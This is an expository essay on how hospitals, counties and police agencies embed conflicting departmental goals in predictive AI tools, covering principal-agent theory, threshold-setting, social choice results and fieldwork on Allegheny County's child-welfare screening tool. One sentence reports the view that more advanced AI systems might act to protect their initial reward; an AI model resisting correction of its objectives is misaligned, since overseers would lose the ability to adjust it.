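# Conflicting objectives inside the institutions that deploy AI

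## How an institution gives an AI system its goals

Hospitals, police forces, county agencies and companies use AI systems to rank patients, forecast crime, screen applicants and answer customers. A deploying institution is the organisation that puts such a system to use, whether it built the system or bought it. Groups within the institution have different duties and can want different things from the same software, though people commonly speak of the system as serving "the hospital" or "the county", as if the organisation had a single aim. This raises the question of whose wishes end up in the system and how they get there.

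Suppose a hospital buys a risk score, a program that gives every inpatient a number from 0 to 100 each hour. Each group in the hospital reasonably wants what it has to answer for. The finance office, which answers for the budget, paid for the score in the hope of shorter stays and fewer costly transfers to intensive care. The lawyers answer for liability and want a record that will stand up in court if a patient dies. Nurses answer for the patient in the bed and want a warning early enough to act on. Ward managers answer for how many patients the wards can take, so they want beds free by noon. The procurement staff, who chose the vendor and wrote the contract, answer for the price and for following the purchasing rules. The chief executive answers to the board for all of it.

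In economics, a principal is a person or group on whose behalf someone else acts. The hospital's groups are its internal principals, and misalignment is a gap between what the system does and what a principal wants. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. For example, a score that flags patients too late but leaves a complete log meets the lawyers' needs but not the nurses'. This is easy to overlook in the mathematics because, as Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) point out in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, an optimisation problem normally treats a decision as belonging to a single agent, even when analysts, engineers and executives all contribute to it.

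### From past cases to a score

To train a predictive model, developers collect past cases and record what staff could have known at the time, such as age or blood pressure, and what happened afterwards. The outcome they choose for the model to predict is called the target. For a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the target is a child's removal from home within two years. A training procedure then adjusts the model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. For a new case, the model returns a score, usually an estimated probability of the target.

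*Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes an example from Philadelphia's probation department. Each training case was the start of a term of probation. The inputs included earlier jail stays, age and zip code, and the outcome was whatever offence, if any, the person committed in the next two years. The third version of the model used 119,988 cases and a random forest, a method that pools the forecasts of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts cases through a chain of comparisons.

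Often the records don't include the outcome people care about, so developers use a proxy, a measurable outcome that stands in for it. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff but cannot measure "good", and so settles for a model that predicts sales figures, though the employer may still describe it as identifying good staff.

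A language model gets its goals partly from its developer and partly from the institution that deploys it. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The deploying institution seldom does either kind of training. It writes standing instructions in ordinary language, which the software places before every conversation. A hospital might instruct its telephone assistant to be warm, keep calls short, avoid anything that creates liability, and urge callers with chest pain to seek help. Each instruction can come from a different department, without the departments discussing how they conflict. With a predictive model, the institution has to settle on a target before training, because the target must be a definite column of data. With written instructions, it can leave the disagreement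 unresolved when the system goes into use, and the model's earlier training then affects which instruction it follows.

### Where somebody's goal gets in

An institution gives a predictive system its goals at seven points: the target, the training data, the weight given to each type of error, the threshold, the interface and its records, the rules on overrides, and the measures it uses to judge its staff. Some also apply to language models.

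Data scientists usually choose the target with the business or product managers who commissioned the work. When the institution buys a finished product, the vendor has normally already chosen the target. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a tool for teaching about this choice, describes a gap between developers, who may take the target as given and concentrate on accuracy, and managers in non-technical roles, who do not know what the target implies.

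*Problem Formulation and Fairness* describes how two teams ended up building a credit-score classifier, which nobody had set out to do, by working around missing data. It draws on six months that one author spent as a data scientist inside an American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its project manager wanted better "quality" leads so that dealers would keep buying. Some colleagues thought quality meant salary, and others thought it meant that the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on a lead that the particular dealer would finance. But few dealers reported whom they had approved, so there was too little data to train on. The teams switched to predicting credit scores, which they had for about a tenth of leads and only as ranges. They then switched to predicting whether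 a score exceeded 500, because market lore held that this was the level that mattered. A credit score now stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for quality. The models did little better than chance on leads close to 500, and the company halted the project.

That is a single project, but interviews suggest that the pattern is common. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) covers interviews with fifteen data scientists in health care and education, who mostly built targets from whatever data they had. They weighed validity (whether the target captures what they mean) against accuracy, simplicity, cost and ease of transfer to other sites, and they often compromised on validity. One analyst had combined several outcomes into a measure of student "engagement". Engineers and product managers distrusted the measure when it contradicted their beliefs about their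 new features. The analyst still thought it was more valid, but switched to a single outcome that they accepted as "hard data". In effect, the people whose work was being evaluated had helped choose the measure. This is only the analyst's account, and the product managers might say that they could not act on a number nobody could explain to them.

Institutions rarely choose what their training data contains with an AI system in mind. Staff collected it for billing, case management or some other purpose, and the National Institute of Justice (2013), in *Predicting Recidivism Risk*, notes that an agency's data reflects choices by people long since retired about what to carry over from older systems. This can end a project. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues had an accurate model for coeliac disease, then realised that the patients with test results were those who had already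 looked ill to a doctor, whereas the clinic wanted to screen everyone. The team found no way round this and abandoned the project.

An institution can also give its groups a say in the inputs. In Philadelphia, the researchers added variables that particular officials cared about, even ones they expected to predict little, because including such variables barely reduces a random forest's accuracy. Barnes told the National Institute of Justice that this helped win support. Those officials would have had far more influence over the tool if they had helped choose its target or decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error.

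Error costs express how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Barnes insisted that this value judgment belongs to an agency's leaders, who have to live with the mistakes, and not to its statisticians. The leaders in Philadelphia first said that missing one future serious offender was as bad as supervising ten people needlessly. A model built on that ratio put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could handle. After weeks of studying caseloads, the leaders had concluded that they could supervise at most about 15 percent of cases as high risk, and further rounds of modelling brought the ratio down to about 2.6. In the data used to build the final version, the model flagged 18,812 cases as high risk, of which 7,112 led to a serious offence and 11,700 did not. It missed another 4,468 cases that led to a serious offence. The ratio was supposed to express a judgment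 about harm, but it fell because the department had a limited number of probation officers, even though the harm of a crime such as robbery had not changed.

Police in Durham, England, made a similar choice for a tool that informed custody decisions. According to the University of Cambridge's article *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, a senior member of the force's staff said the worst error was to forecast low risk for someone who turned out to be high risk. The researchers tuned the model to avoid that error. It was right about 63 percent of the time overall, but 98 percent accurate at avoiding that mistake. Durham stopped using the tool in 2021, citing the resources needed to keep refining it under proper legal and ethical oversight, the campaign group Fair Trials reports.

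The threshold is the score at or above which the institution acts. In theory, a formula derives it from how bad each kind of error is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) explains that acting at a 5 percent risk means accepting up to 19 false alarms for each true case, while acting at 40 percent means accepting up to three for every two. It holds that the choice should rest on medical grounds, not statistical ones. However, *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reviews the literature and finds that people who set medical thresholds have generally not derived them from what is at stake for patients. It finds no stated rationale for one cut-off, a risk of 1.7 percent in guidelines on preventive treatment for women who may develop breast cancer. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) adds that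 in many settings practitioners pick the threshold on predictive performance alone, so it does not change with the number of staff available to respond.

In such settings the decision falls by default to a data scientist or a vendor. Even a default setting reflects a judgment about errors. A cut-off of one half, for example, makes sense if a false alarm and a missed case are equally harmful, but few nurses would consider them equally harmful for a patient who may be about to collapse.

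There is less research on the interface, though the invented hospital shows why it matters. The vendor's designers and the hospital's IT department usually decide whether a nurse sees a number, a colour or an alarm that she must dismiss before continuing. Lawyers tend to have views on what the system logs, because a record of every alarm and response can help the hospital's defence, or badly damage it if staff did not respond. A nurse who knows about the log may also answer alarms just to have a response recorded.

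An override is a decision by staff that departs from the system's recommendation. Senior managers normally write the rules on when frontline staff (those who use the system on individual cases) may override it and whether they must give reasons. Philadelphia put everyone the tool scored as high risk under the same supervision protocol. Barnes defended this as fairer than leaving a person's treatment to an officer who might dislike them. The protocol also moved discretion from the officers to the leaders who had set the categories.

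Management, often with finance, sets the measures the institution uses to judge its staff, and these can undo every earlier choice. If the hospital rates its ward managers on how early they discharge patients, a low risk score becomes a reason to send someone home, even if the vendor built the score only to warn that a patient is getting worse.

### What the groups disagree about

Departments may disagree about what a model should predict. Finance may want the hospital's score to forecast long, expensive stays, while nurses want it to forecast deterioration in the next few hours. Changing the alert threshold can't settle this, because the two groups need different predictions. Even when everyone agrees to predict deterioration, they may disagree about which errors are worse. Lawyers may worry more about missed cases, and ward managers about a night of false alarms. They can settle that dispute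 by choosing a threshold without changing the model or, if developers build the trade-off into training, by deciding how heavily to weight each kind of error.

People can also agree on the target and the errors but disagree about what the output is for. A clinic that can predict which patients will miss their appointments may double-book those slots, which protects its income but leaves two people waiting if both turn up. It may instead offer those patients transport or help with childcare. A more accurate model would not settle this disagreement. Hospitals may be slow to notice such disputes. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2025), in *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, reported that hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care, and quoted a researcher's warning that billing and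 scheduling tools can create "barriers to care".

All of these are conflicts inside the institution. Conflict between the institution and the people it acts on is a separate matter, and either kind can occur without the other. Passi and Barocas describe how some American universities use predictions of what applicants will pay. A university can split one needy student's $20,000 scholarship into four discounts for richer applicants, who then pay the rest of their fees, and gain $240,000 over four years. Admissions, finance and the president's office might all welcome this, but it harms a poorer applicant, who was never one of the system's principals.

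### Telling conflict from other causes

Almost any institution contains some disagreement, so its presence does not show that it caused a failure. If the failure would have happened even with all the internal principals in agreement, the cause is a poor proxy, bad data or a technical fault. Suppose the hospital's score misses a patient with sepsis. If the laboratory feed had broken down, agreement among the departments would not have prevented the miss. If ward managers had raised the threshold over the nurses' objections, to stop alarms from delaying discharges, then conflict was a cause.

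LaCroix's analysis supports this distinction. LaCroix argues that badly specified objectives, poor information about what a system is doing, and differences among principals can each cause misalignment on their own, and that fixing one of these problems does not guarantee fixing the others.

Real cases can also be sorted this way, though less neatly. CarCorp's staff disagreed at first about what a good lead was, but they agreed on a definition, and the project failed because it lacked data. In another of the interviews by Guerdan and colleagues, a company used the usual accuracy measure for an essay-marking model and found that the model almost never gave the top mark, while some students rewrote an essay dozens of times trying to get it. This was a technical fault that no department had wanted. Philadelphia's first cost ratio failed because one group of leaders wanted two things that its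 staffing could not deliver together. This scarcity would have been a problem even without a rival department.

The engagement measure is harder to classify. Taken alone, it is a weak proxy, which the test would attribute to something other than conflict. But the analyst had a better measure and dropped it because colleagues would not accept it. LaCroix also allows for the sources of misalignment to affect one another in practice, even though they can be separated in analysis. So wherever a poor proxy turns up, whoever applies the test must also find out whether the groups would have chosen that proxy had they agreed on what they wanted. The system's outputs cannot show this, so it takes evidence of how people made the choice, including which alternatives someone proposed and who rejected them.

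## What theory predicts when one system serves several principals

Economists have long studied what happens when one person works for several others who want different things. Their best-known results concern agents who earn a wage, get tired and dislike risk, so only some apply to a risk score or a language model. Theories about how groups combine their members' wishes apply whether a person or a system does the work.

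### One agent, several bosses

In the basic principal-agent model, a principal hires an agent but cannot see how hard the agent works, so the principal ties pay to the result, which also depends on luck. A bigger bonus for good results brings out more effort but makes the agent's income less certain, and an agent who dislikes risk will want higher average pay in return. The principal therefore offers a smaller bonus, and gets less effort, than if the agent did not mind risk.

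In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) extended this model to several principals who each make the agent a separate offer. One of their examples is a brand manager who reports to both a marketing and a financial vice-president, each with some control over the manager's pay. The manager cares only about total pay, so either vice-president can take back some of what the other has put in.

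As a result, the principals' incentives partly cancel. This matters most for government agencies, which often answer to many principals. The economist Avinash Dixit applied the model to them, and his *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (2002) compares the theory with case studies of public bodies.

An invented example shows how the cancelling works. A county analyst has two separate tasks, budget forecasts and safety reviews. Each unit of progress on forecasts is worth $10 to the finance office and nothing to the child-protection office, and the reverse is true of safety reviews. Suppose the two offices would offer $5 a unit for either task if they set the analyst's pay together. If they set it separately, the finance office offers $6.67 a unit for forecasts and the child-protection office deducts $3.33, so the analyst earns $3.33 a unit. The offices swap roles for safety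 reviews. The deduction benefits the office that makes it because it captures part of the other office's bonus. The analyst accepts it in exchange for a higher fixed salary and a steadier income. In a real county, the deduction might take the form of complaints that the analyst spends too long on forecasts.

In this version of the model, principals who act together offer b/(1 + c) per unit, where b is their total gain per unit and c measures how costly it is to make the agent bear risk. When n principals act separately, their offers add up to b/(1 + nc), so adding principals weakens the agent's incentives even if the total gain stays the same. In the example, b is $10, c is 1 and n is 2.

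Bernheim and Whinston suggest two remedies besides getting the principals to cooperate. An outsider can pay the principals in a way that aligns their interests, or an intermediary can collect all their offers and present the agent with a single offer. A product manager who gathers requests from every department and gives the developers one list is an informal version of the intermediary. Both remedies fail if people bypass them, for example if departments can still take their requests directly to the developers.

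### Measured and unmeasured tasks

Even a single principal can distort an agent's work by rewarding only the part that is easy to measure, a problem Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) retells their example of a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher spends more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may then serve the school better, even though it gives the teacher no financial reason to raise scores.

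Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that this problem is especially serious in public agencies. Some of their goals are hard to measure. A tax office, for example, can count the money its collectors bring in more easily than the annoyance they cause. Often nobody has agreed on how to weight the goals, either. Tirole gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which must curb pollution at a "reasonable" cost to industry. Without these two difficulties, an agency could reward its staff on a weighted mix of goals as easily as a firm rewards profit.

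Measured work crowds out other work more in some settings than in others. Burgess, Propper and colleagues (2012), in *Incentives in the Public Sector*, studied performance pay in a government agency. It had no effect on output on average, but raised it in small teams and lowered it in large ones. It also had little effect on measures of quality, which they attribute to differences in how the agency measured output and quality. So the theory is more useful for identifying where work might be neglected than for predicting how much will be.

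### When the agent is software

LaCroix builds on the principal-agent model and treats badly specified objectives, poor information and differences among principals as three axes of misalignment. Reducing misalignment on one axis can increase it on another. For instance, a hospital that gives more groups a say may find it harder to write a single objective.

LaCroix classes developers, companies, compliance officers and end users as "shareholders" and the people a system affects as "stakeholders", and argues that misalignment is most consequential when the two groups are distinct. A hospital's internal principals are nearly all shareholders. The framework allows for conflict among them, but LaCroix describes it in little detail.

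LaCroix also points out that a human agent brings values to the job, while an artificial agent has only the objectives that people programmed into it. This undercuts part of the analogy with common agency. Bernheim and Whinston proved that if the agent does not care which action it takes, principals who act separately reach the same outcome as principals who cooperate. A risk score has no preferences among actions, and nobody has to pay it to bear risk, so conflict among departments is no reason to expect it to slack.

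This is only partly reassuring, because the principals' gains in Bernheim and Whinston's model are sums of money, which they can in effect pay one another through the agent's wage. The cooperative outcome is the one with the largest total gain. A hospital's lawyers cannot use a risk score to compensate ward managers for a lower threshold, so nothing pushes the departments towards the largest total. In *Common Agency and Coordination*, Dixit, Grossman and Helpman show that when gains transfer less freely, principals with complete information can still reach an efficient outcome, meaning that no change would help one of them without hurting another. But many outcomes are efficient in this sense, including some that give one department everything it wants.

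The original prediction does apply to the people around the system, since data scientists, vendors and nurses are all paid and often answer to more than one boss. The analyst who gave up the better measure of student engagement had to satisfy colleagues, and the model learned the target that resulted.

The multitask result also applies to the software itself, though by a different mechanism. A teacher moves limited hours from one task to another, whereas a training procedure searches for the settings that score best on its target, and other goals benefit only if those settings happen to serve them too. If long stays and sudden deterioration mostly affect the same patients, a score trained for the finance office will also help the nurses. Where the two goals diverge, training will select settings that do slightly better on the finance office's goal, however much worse they do on the nurses'.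 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should sometimes reward a measurable outcome less than they could. For example, a strong reward for speed may cause a self-driving car to lose whatever it had learned from a weaker signal about cooperating with other drivers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument concerns incomplete contracts. No employment contract covers every situation, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive and courts cannot verify every fact. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Law and custom fill many of the gaps. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way even if the contract does not mention it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that designers and machines do not bargain over rewards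 as people do over contracts, so the results about bargaining apply less clearly. They allow that more advanced systems might act to protect their initial reward.

Some gaps in an institution's instructions exist because its departments could not agree on what the instructions should be. An experienced nurse can fill such a gap with judgment, but a risk score cannot. A language model can fill many of them because it has learned a great deal about human customs from its training text, though its developer's choices also affect how it fills them.

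### How institutions live with conflicting goals

The economic models assume that each principal pursues a definite goal. Researchers who studied how firms make decisions found that goals were less definite. In a 1962 paper, the organisation theorist James March described the business firm as a political coalition whose goals emerge from bargaining among its members. Richard Cyert and March developed the idea in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, arguing that firms rarely settle their internal conflicts but keep them tolerable, which they called "quasi-resolution of conflict".

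Firms do this in several ways. Each department handles its own part of a problem and judges it by its own goal. It looks for a result that is good enough, which leaves room for other departments to do the same. The firm also attends to its goals in turn. It may accept awkward orders to please customers, then smooth out production once factory managers complain. Nobody has to state how much lost output customer satisfaction is worth. A hospital might similarly discharge patients quickly during a winter bed shortage, then become more cautious after a death.

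Such conflict can be useful, and Tirole argues that governments sometimes create it deliberately. A lenient ministry may oversee a public enterprise until the enterprise runs up a large deficit, and then a stricter finance ministry takes over. The threat of that takeover encourages the enterprise to behave. Ministries that each argue for a particular interest also bring out information about a policy's advantages and drawbacks. An institution that makes its departments agree too early could lose some of that information.

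Training a predictive model makes quasi-resolution harder because the training needs a single quantity to improve. Laufer and colleagues explain that developers who combine several goals into one objective usually have to decide how much weight each goal gets. Those weights then apply to every patient all year, so the departments can no longer take turns getting priority.

Developers can instead turn one goal into a limit, such as a maximum of 120 alarms a day, and pursue the other goal within it. This resembles the "good enough" standards that Cyert and March described. But a limit still implies a trade-off. A hospital that rules out a 121st alarm has implicitly decided that the chance of saving a patient with it does not justify the extra work.

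The institution can still avoid settling the conflict. It can describe the score as "decision support" and let each group read its own purpose into the phrase. It can change the threshold when beds run short, or let staff override the score, which leaves nurses and ward managers to argue over each patient. It can also give a language model conflicting instructions, though some developers supply a written ranking of whose instructions come first. If Cyert and March were right, unresolved conflict should show up as frequent overrides, unexplained changes of threshold and statements of purpose too vague for anyone to oppose.

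### From the cost of errors to a threshold

Some disagreements can be put into numbers exactly. Let p be the probability that a patient will deteriorate, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed case (a false negative). If staff act, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. If they do nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is at least as good as waiting when

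(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN). Staff should therefore act when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The rule assumes that only errors do harm, that staff can respond to every alarm and that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 20 percent do deteriorate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a missed case to the harm from a false alarm. If a missed case is k times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + k). Police in Durham made a judgment about this ratio when they decided which error they feared more.

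Suppose that the hospital's lawyers consider a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, the nurses consider it three times as bad, and the ward managers consider the two equally bad. Their thresholds are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50. Suppose also that, of 1,000 patients, 700 have a 2 percent risk of deteriorating, 180 a 15 percent risk, 80 a 35 percent risk and 40 a 70 percent risk. On average, 97 of the 1,000 will deteriorate.

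| Principal | Threshold | Patients acted on | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.10 | 300 | 83 | 14 | 217 |
| Nurses | 0.25 | 120 | 56 | 41 | 64 |
| Ward managers | 0.50 | 40 | 28 | 69 | 12 |

All three groups accept the same model and predictions, yet the lawyers would act on more than seven times as many patients as the ward managers. They cannot use evidence about the model's accuracy to decide who is right. A better model could still make the dispute less important. If it gave almost every patient a score close to 0 or 1, all three thresholds would pick out nearly the same people.

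Limited staffing can also settle the disagreement without anyone changing their mind. If the hospital can answer only 120 alarms, it cannot use the lawyers' threshold. It will act as if a missed case were between about 1.9 and 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm, because any ratio in that range selects the same 120 patients. Philadelphia's ratio fell for a similar reason.

### When no threshold will do

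A threshold can settle a dispute only if the groups agree on how the model should rank people. Suppose a county can visit two of four families. Its leaders, who are responsible for the number of foster places, want the model to predict removal from home, while its call screeners want it to predict serious injury. The two predictions can rank families differently because a court may remove a child over long neglect that never causes an injury.

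| Family | Chance of removal within two years | Chance of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4% |
| B | 30% | 8% |
| C | 20% | 12% |
| D | 10% | 16% |

The leaders want to visit families A and B, and the screeners want to visit C and D. If the county ranks families by the chance of removal, lowering the threshold adds C and then D but keeps A and B on the list. No threshold selects only C and D, and the screeners can reach D only if the county visits every family.

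In real data the two rankings would probably overlap, and the groups would disagree only about the families that the rankings place differently. A county could count these families by training a model for each target and comparing the lists. It could also use both models and visit any family that scores high on either. It would then need a threshold for each model, and would have to decide how to divide its visits between the two kinds of risk.

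### Where the weights come from

Two famous theorems about combining different people's wishes are easy to overstate. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the first in 1951. It concerns methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow set four conditions. The method must work for any set of individual rankings, rank one option above another whenever everyone does, compare two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not let any single person always get their way. He proved that no method can meet all four conditions and always produce a consistent ranking.

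Choosing a target shows the difficulty. Suppose that the county is considering removal, injury and repeat calls about the same family.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance office | Removal | Injury | Repeat calls |
| Screeners | Injury | Repeat calls | Removal |
| Lawyers | Repeat calls | Removal | Injury |

The groups prefer removal to injury, injury to repeat calls, and repeat calls to removal, each by two votes to one, so every option loses to one of the others. If the meeting first compares removal with injury and then compares the winner with repeat calls, repeat calls win. A different order produces a different winner, so whoever sets the agenda can decide the target.

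Majority voting can avoid this outcome despite Arrow's theorem. The three hospital thresholds lie along a line, and each group likes a threshold less the further it moves in either direction from the group's own choice. In such cases, majority voting selects the middle option, here 0.25. The theorem also covers only methods that use rankings, so it does not rule out methods that take account of how strongly people feel.

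In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how to combine several people's preferences into one objective. Suppose that each person makes consistent choices between gambles, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility, a number expressing how good an outcome is for it, must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem suits risk scores well because acting on a score is a gamble. But it assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and it does not supply the weights.

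The weights are hard to find because people's utilities have no common unit. Suppose the hospital sets the cost of a false alarm at 1 for every group and averages their costs for a missed case, which are 9 for the lawyers, 3 for the nurses and 1 for the ward managers. The resulting threshold is about 0.19. If it sets the cost of a missed case at 1 instead, a false alarm costs the lawyers 1/9, the nurses 1/3 and the ward managers 1, and averaging those gives a threshold of 0.325. The groups' views are the same in both calculations, but a patient with a 25 percent risk sets off an alarm only under the first, because it gives the lawyers more influence while the second favours the ward managers.

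Even with a common unit, the hospital must choose how to combine the costs. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) mentions a utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of everyone's benefits, and an egalitarian rule, which maximises the benefit of whoever has least. If a false alarm costs every group 1, the three groups' costs add up to 833 at the lawyers' threshold, 725 at the nurses' and 933 at the ward managers', so the utilitarian rule leads to the nurses' threshold. The lawyers bear the highest cost at all three thresholds, and their cost is lowest at 0.10, so the egalitarian rule leads to that threshold. The paper uses the sum for its analysis, which is a reasonable modelling assumption, but a hospital could not learn from its data which rule to use.

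Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise conclude from the work of Arrow and Amartya Sen that any coherent measure of a group's welfare depends on a collective judgment about which values to pursue, and will be misaligned with some people's values. In an institution, someone with authority, perhaps a board, a chief executive or a legislature, has to make that judgment. They can also agree on a fair procedure for making it. LaCroix thinks that agreeing on a procedure can reduce conflict over authority but cannot repair a poor proxy or let people check what a system is doing.

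Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to choose, and real authority, the ability to make the choice happen. A hospital's board may have the right to set the ratio of error costs, but if only the vendor understands how the ratio changes the alarms, the vendor has much of the real authority.

### Why departments may exaggerate

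Whoever sets the weights also has to find out what each group wants, and the groups may have reason to mislead them. Suppose the hospital asks each group for its preferred threshold and averages the answers. Honest answers give about 0.28. A ward manager who wants 0.50 can ask for 1.0 and raise the average to 0.45. The lawyers can then ask for 0, which lowers it to about 0.42. The hospital would do better to use the median, which is 0.25 in all three cases.

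That solution works because thresholds lie on a line. Fickinger and colleagues study a harder case, which they call a multi-principal assistance game. A robot watches several people work, infers what each values and then acts for the whole group. A person working alone with the robot shares its goal and has every reason to teach it well, but when there are several people, each gains by steering the robot towards their own goal.

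They apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about methods of group decision in which everyone has a best strategy regardless of what the others do. Any such method must limit the outcome to two options, let one person choose, or pick at random between methods of these kinds, and none of these would be a good way to run a hospital.

Fickinger and colleagues also show that a computer can quickly work out the most effective exaggeration for one common family of learning methods. These methods match the average behaviour they observe, so a person can calculate what everyone else will contribute and overshoot in the opposite direction. In an earlier version of the paper, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) tested this on a small simulated grid with two people. The second person did best by acting honestly when the two had partly similar preferences, but did better by exaggerating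 when the first cared only about something that did not matter to the second. This suggests that departments may report their goals fairly when those goals overlap, and may exaggerate them when they have little in common.

One proposed remedy is for the robot to learn from work that has real consequences for the person doing it. Someone who pretends to prefer a bad option has to live with its results. If people care enough about those direct results compared with what the robot will do later, honesty becomes their best strategy under any method. Even when they care less than that, there is less room for manipulation. In a vote with three voters and three options, a third of the possible preferences are open to manipulation when voting has no direct consequences. The share falls to a ninth when people care about the direct result of their own choice as much as about the outcome of the vote.

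This gives a county or a hospital a reason to learn from how staff handle real cases as well as from what departments say in meetings. But learning from cases favours the groups whose work produces such evidence. A nurse shows what she values by deciding which patient to see first. The lawyers and the finance office don't handle patients, so the hospital would still have to ask them what they want, and they would have a reason to exaggerate.

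## Fieldwork with frontline staff

Cyert and March's theory suggests that overrides will be common where an institution has left a conflict unsettled. An institution's records may show that a supervisor overrode a score, but they rarely give the full reason, and they leave out whatever staff did to avoid needing an override. To learn about both, researchers have sat beside call screeners, attended case meetings and ridden in patrol cars.

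Fieldwork of this kind is good at uncovering why staff act as they do and what workarounds they use, but poor at showing how common these are, because researchers usually study a few people in one organisation. It cannot show whether children or patients end up better or worse off. Staff may also behave differently in front of a researcher, or use the visit to air a grievance.

### How the Allegheny tool works

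Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool covers reports that Pennsylvania law lets the county investigate or dismiss. When a teacher or relative phones the hotline, a call screener records the allegation, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate, and then a supervisor decides. The county makes more than 80 of these decisions a day.

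The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the design in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The developers started with nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and 800 items of administrative data, such as earlier referrals. The first version predicted both whether someone would report the child again and whether a court would remove the child from home. The county dropped the first prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Later versions predict only whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years of the report. The screener sees the result as a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest).

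The county has attached rules to the score and changed them over time. For several years, a score of 18 or more required an investigation unless the supervisor used an override procedure. By April 2024, the software no longer showed the number in such cases. It displayed "high-risk protocol" if the score was 18 to 20 and the household included a child under 16, and "low-risk protocol" if the score was 1 to 12 and every child was at least seven. The default decision is to investigate high-risk protocol cases and dismiss low-risk protocol cases. Supervisors can change either default, and the county says they do so regularly. The investigators and caseworkers who take over a case never see the score.

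The county says that before 2016, when it used no assessment tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. These figures seem to rely on the model's own measure of risk. A screener trying to judge something other than the chance of removal would not accept them as a count of mistakes, and much of the fieldwork suggests that screeners were judging something else.

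### Safety tonight and risk over two years

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) is based on about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline office. The researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with it. Most of their findings therefore come from what staff told them. The county gave them access but took no part in the analysis or the writing.

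Screeners and supervisors said their job was to decide whether a child was in danger now. One supervisor gave the example of a 15-year-old reported for missing school. The score may be high because the family has a long history with public programmes, but truancy does not put a child that age at high risk. A screener objected more fundamentally to the target, arguing that any involvement by the agency makes removal more likely because "we're the only ones that can remove the children". The county stresses in its description that a judge must order a removal. This is some check on the agency, but judges rule only on families whose cases reach them.

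The county's leaders deliberately chose the longer time horizon. The designers expected screeners to concentrate on the present allegation and wanted the score to make them also consider the longer term. In 2018 a deputy director told a journalist that screeners "want to focus on the immediate allegation, not the child's future risk", and said the task was to get them to trust the score.

Kawakami and colleagues found this explanation incomplete. Some staff did distrust the software. Others thought a two-year forecast, however accurate, should play no part in deciding whether to investigate. Still others were willing to consider long-term risk but did not know how to combine it with a report about what was happening that night. Training might help this last group, but it would not win over those who thought management had chosen the wrong question.

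Many disagreements with the score came from gaps in the data, not from the target, and would exist even if everyone in the county agreed on the tool's purpose. In one case, staff believed the score was high because the records counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the tool left out. Screeners also discounted high scores that they attributed to "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other. In 2018 the county tried to narrow one of these gaps by adding the type of allegation to the model, at the request of staff. As in Philadelphia's probation department, staff had some influence over the inputs and much less over the target.

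Some of the staff valued the tool. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said they used the score when they were unsure or, in one case, short of time. One screener found the score helpful with reports of a dirty house, where she could not tell whether she was seeing a risk to the child or just applying her own standards. Another thought decisions had become more consistent. Scores between about 10 and 14 helped least, and staff generally ignored them.

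### Pressure from two directions

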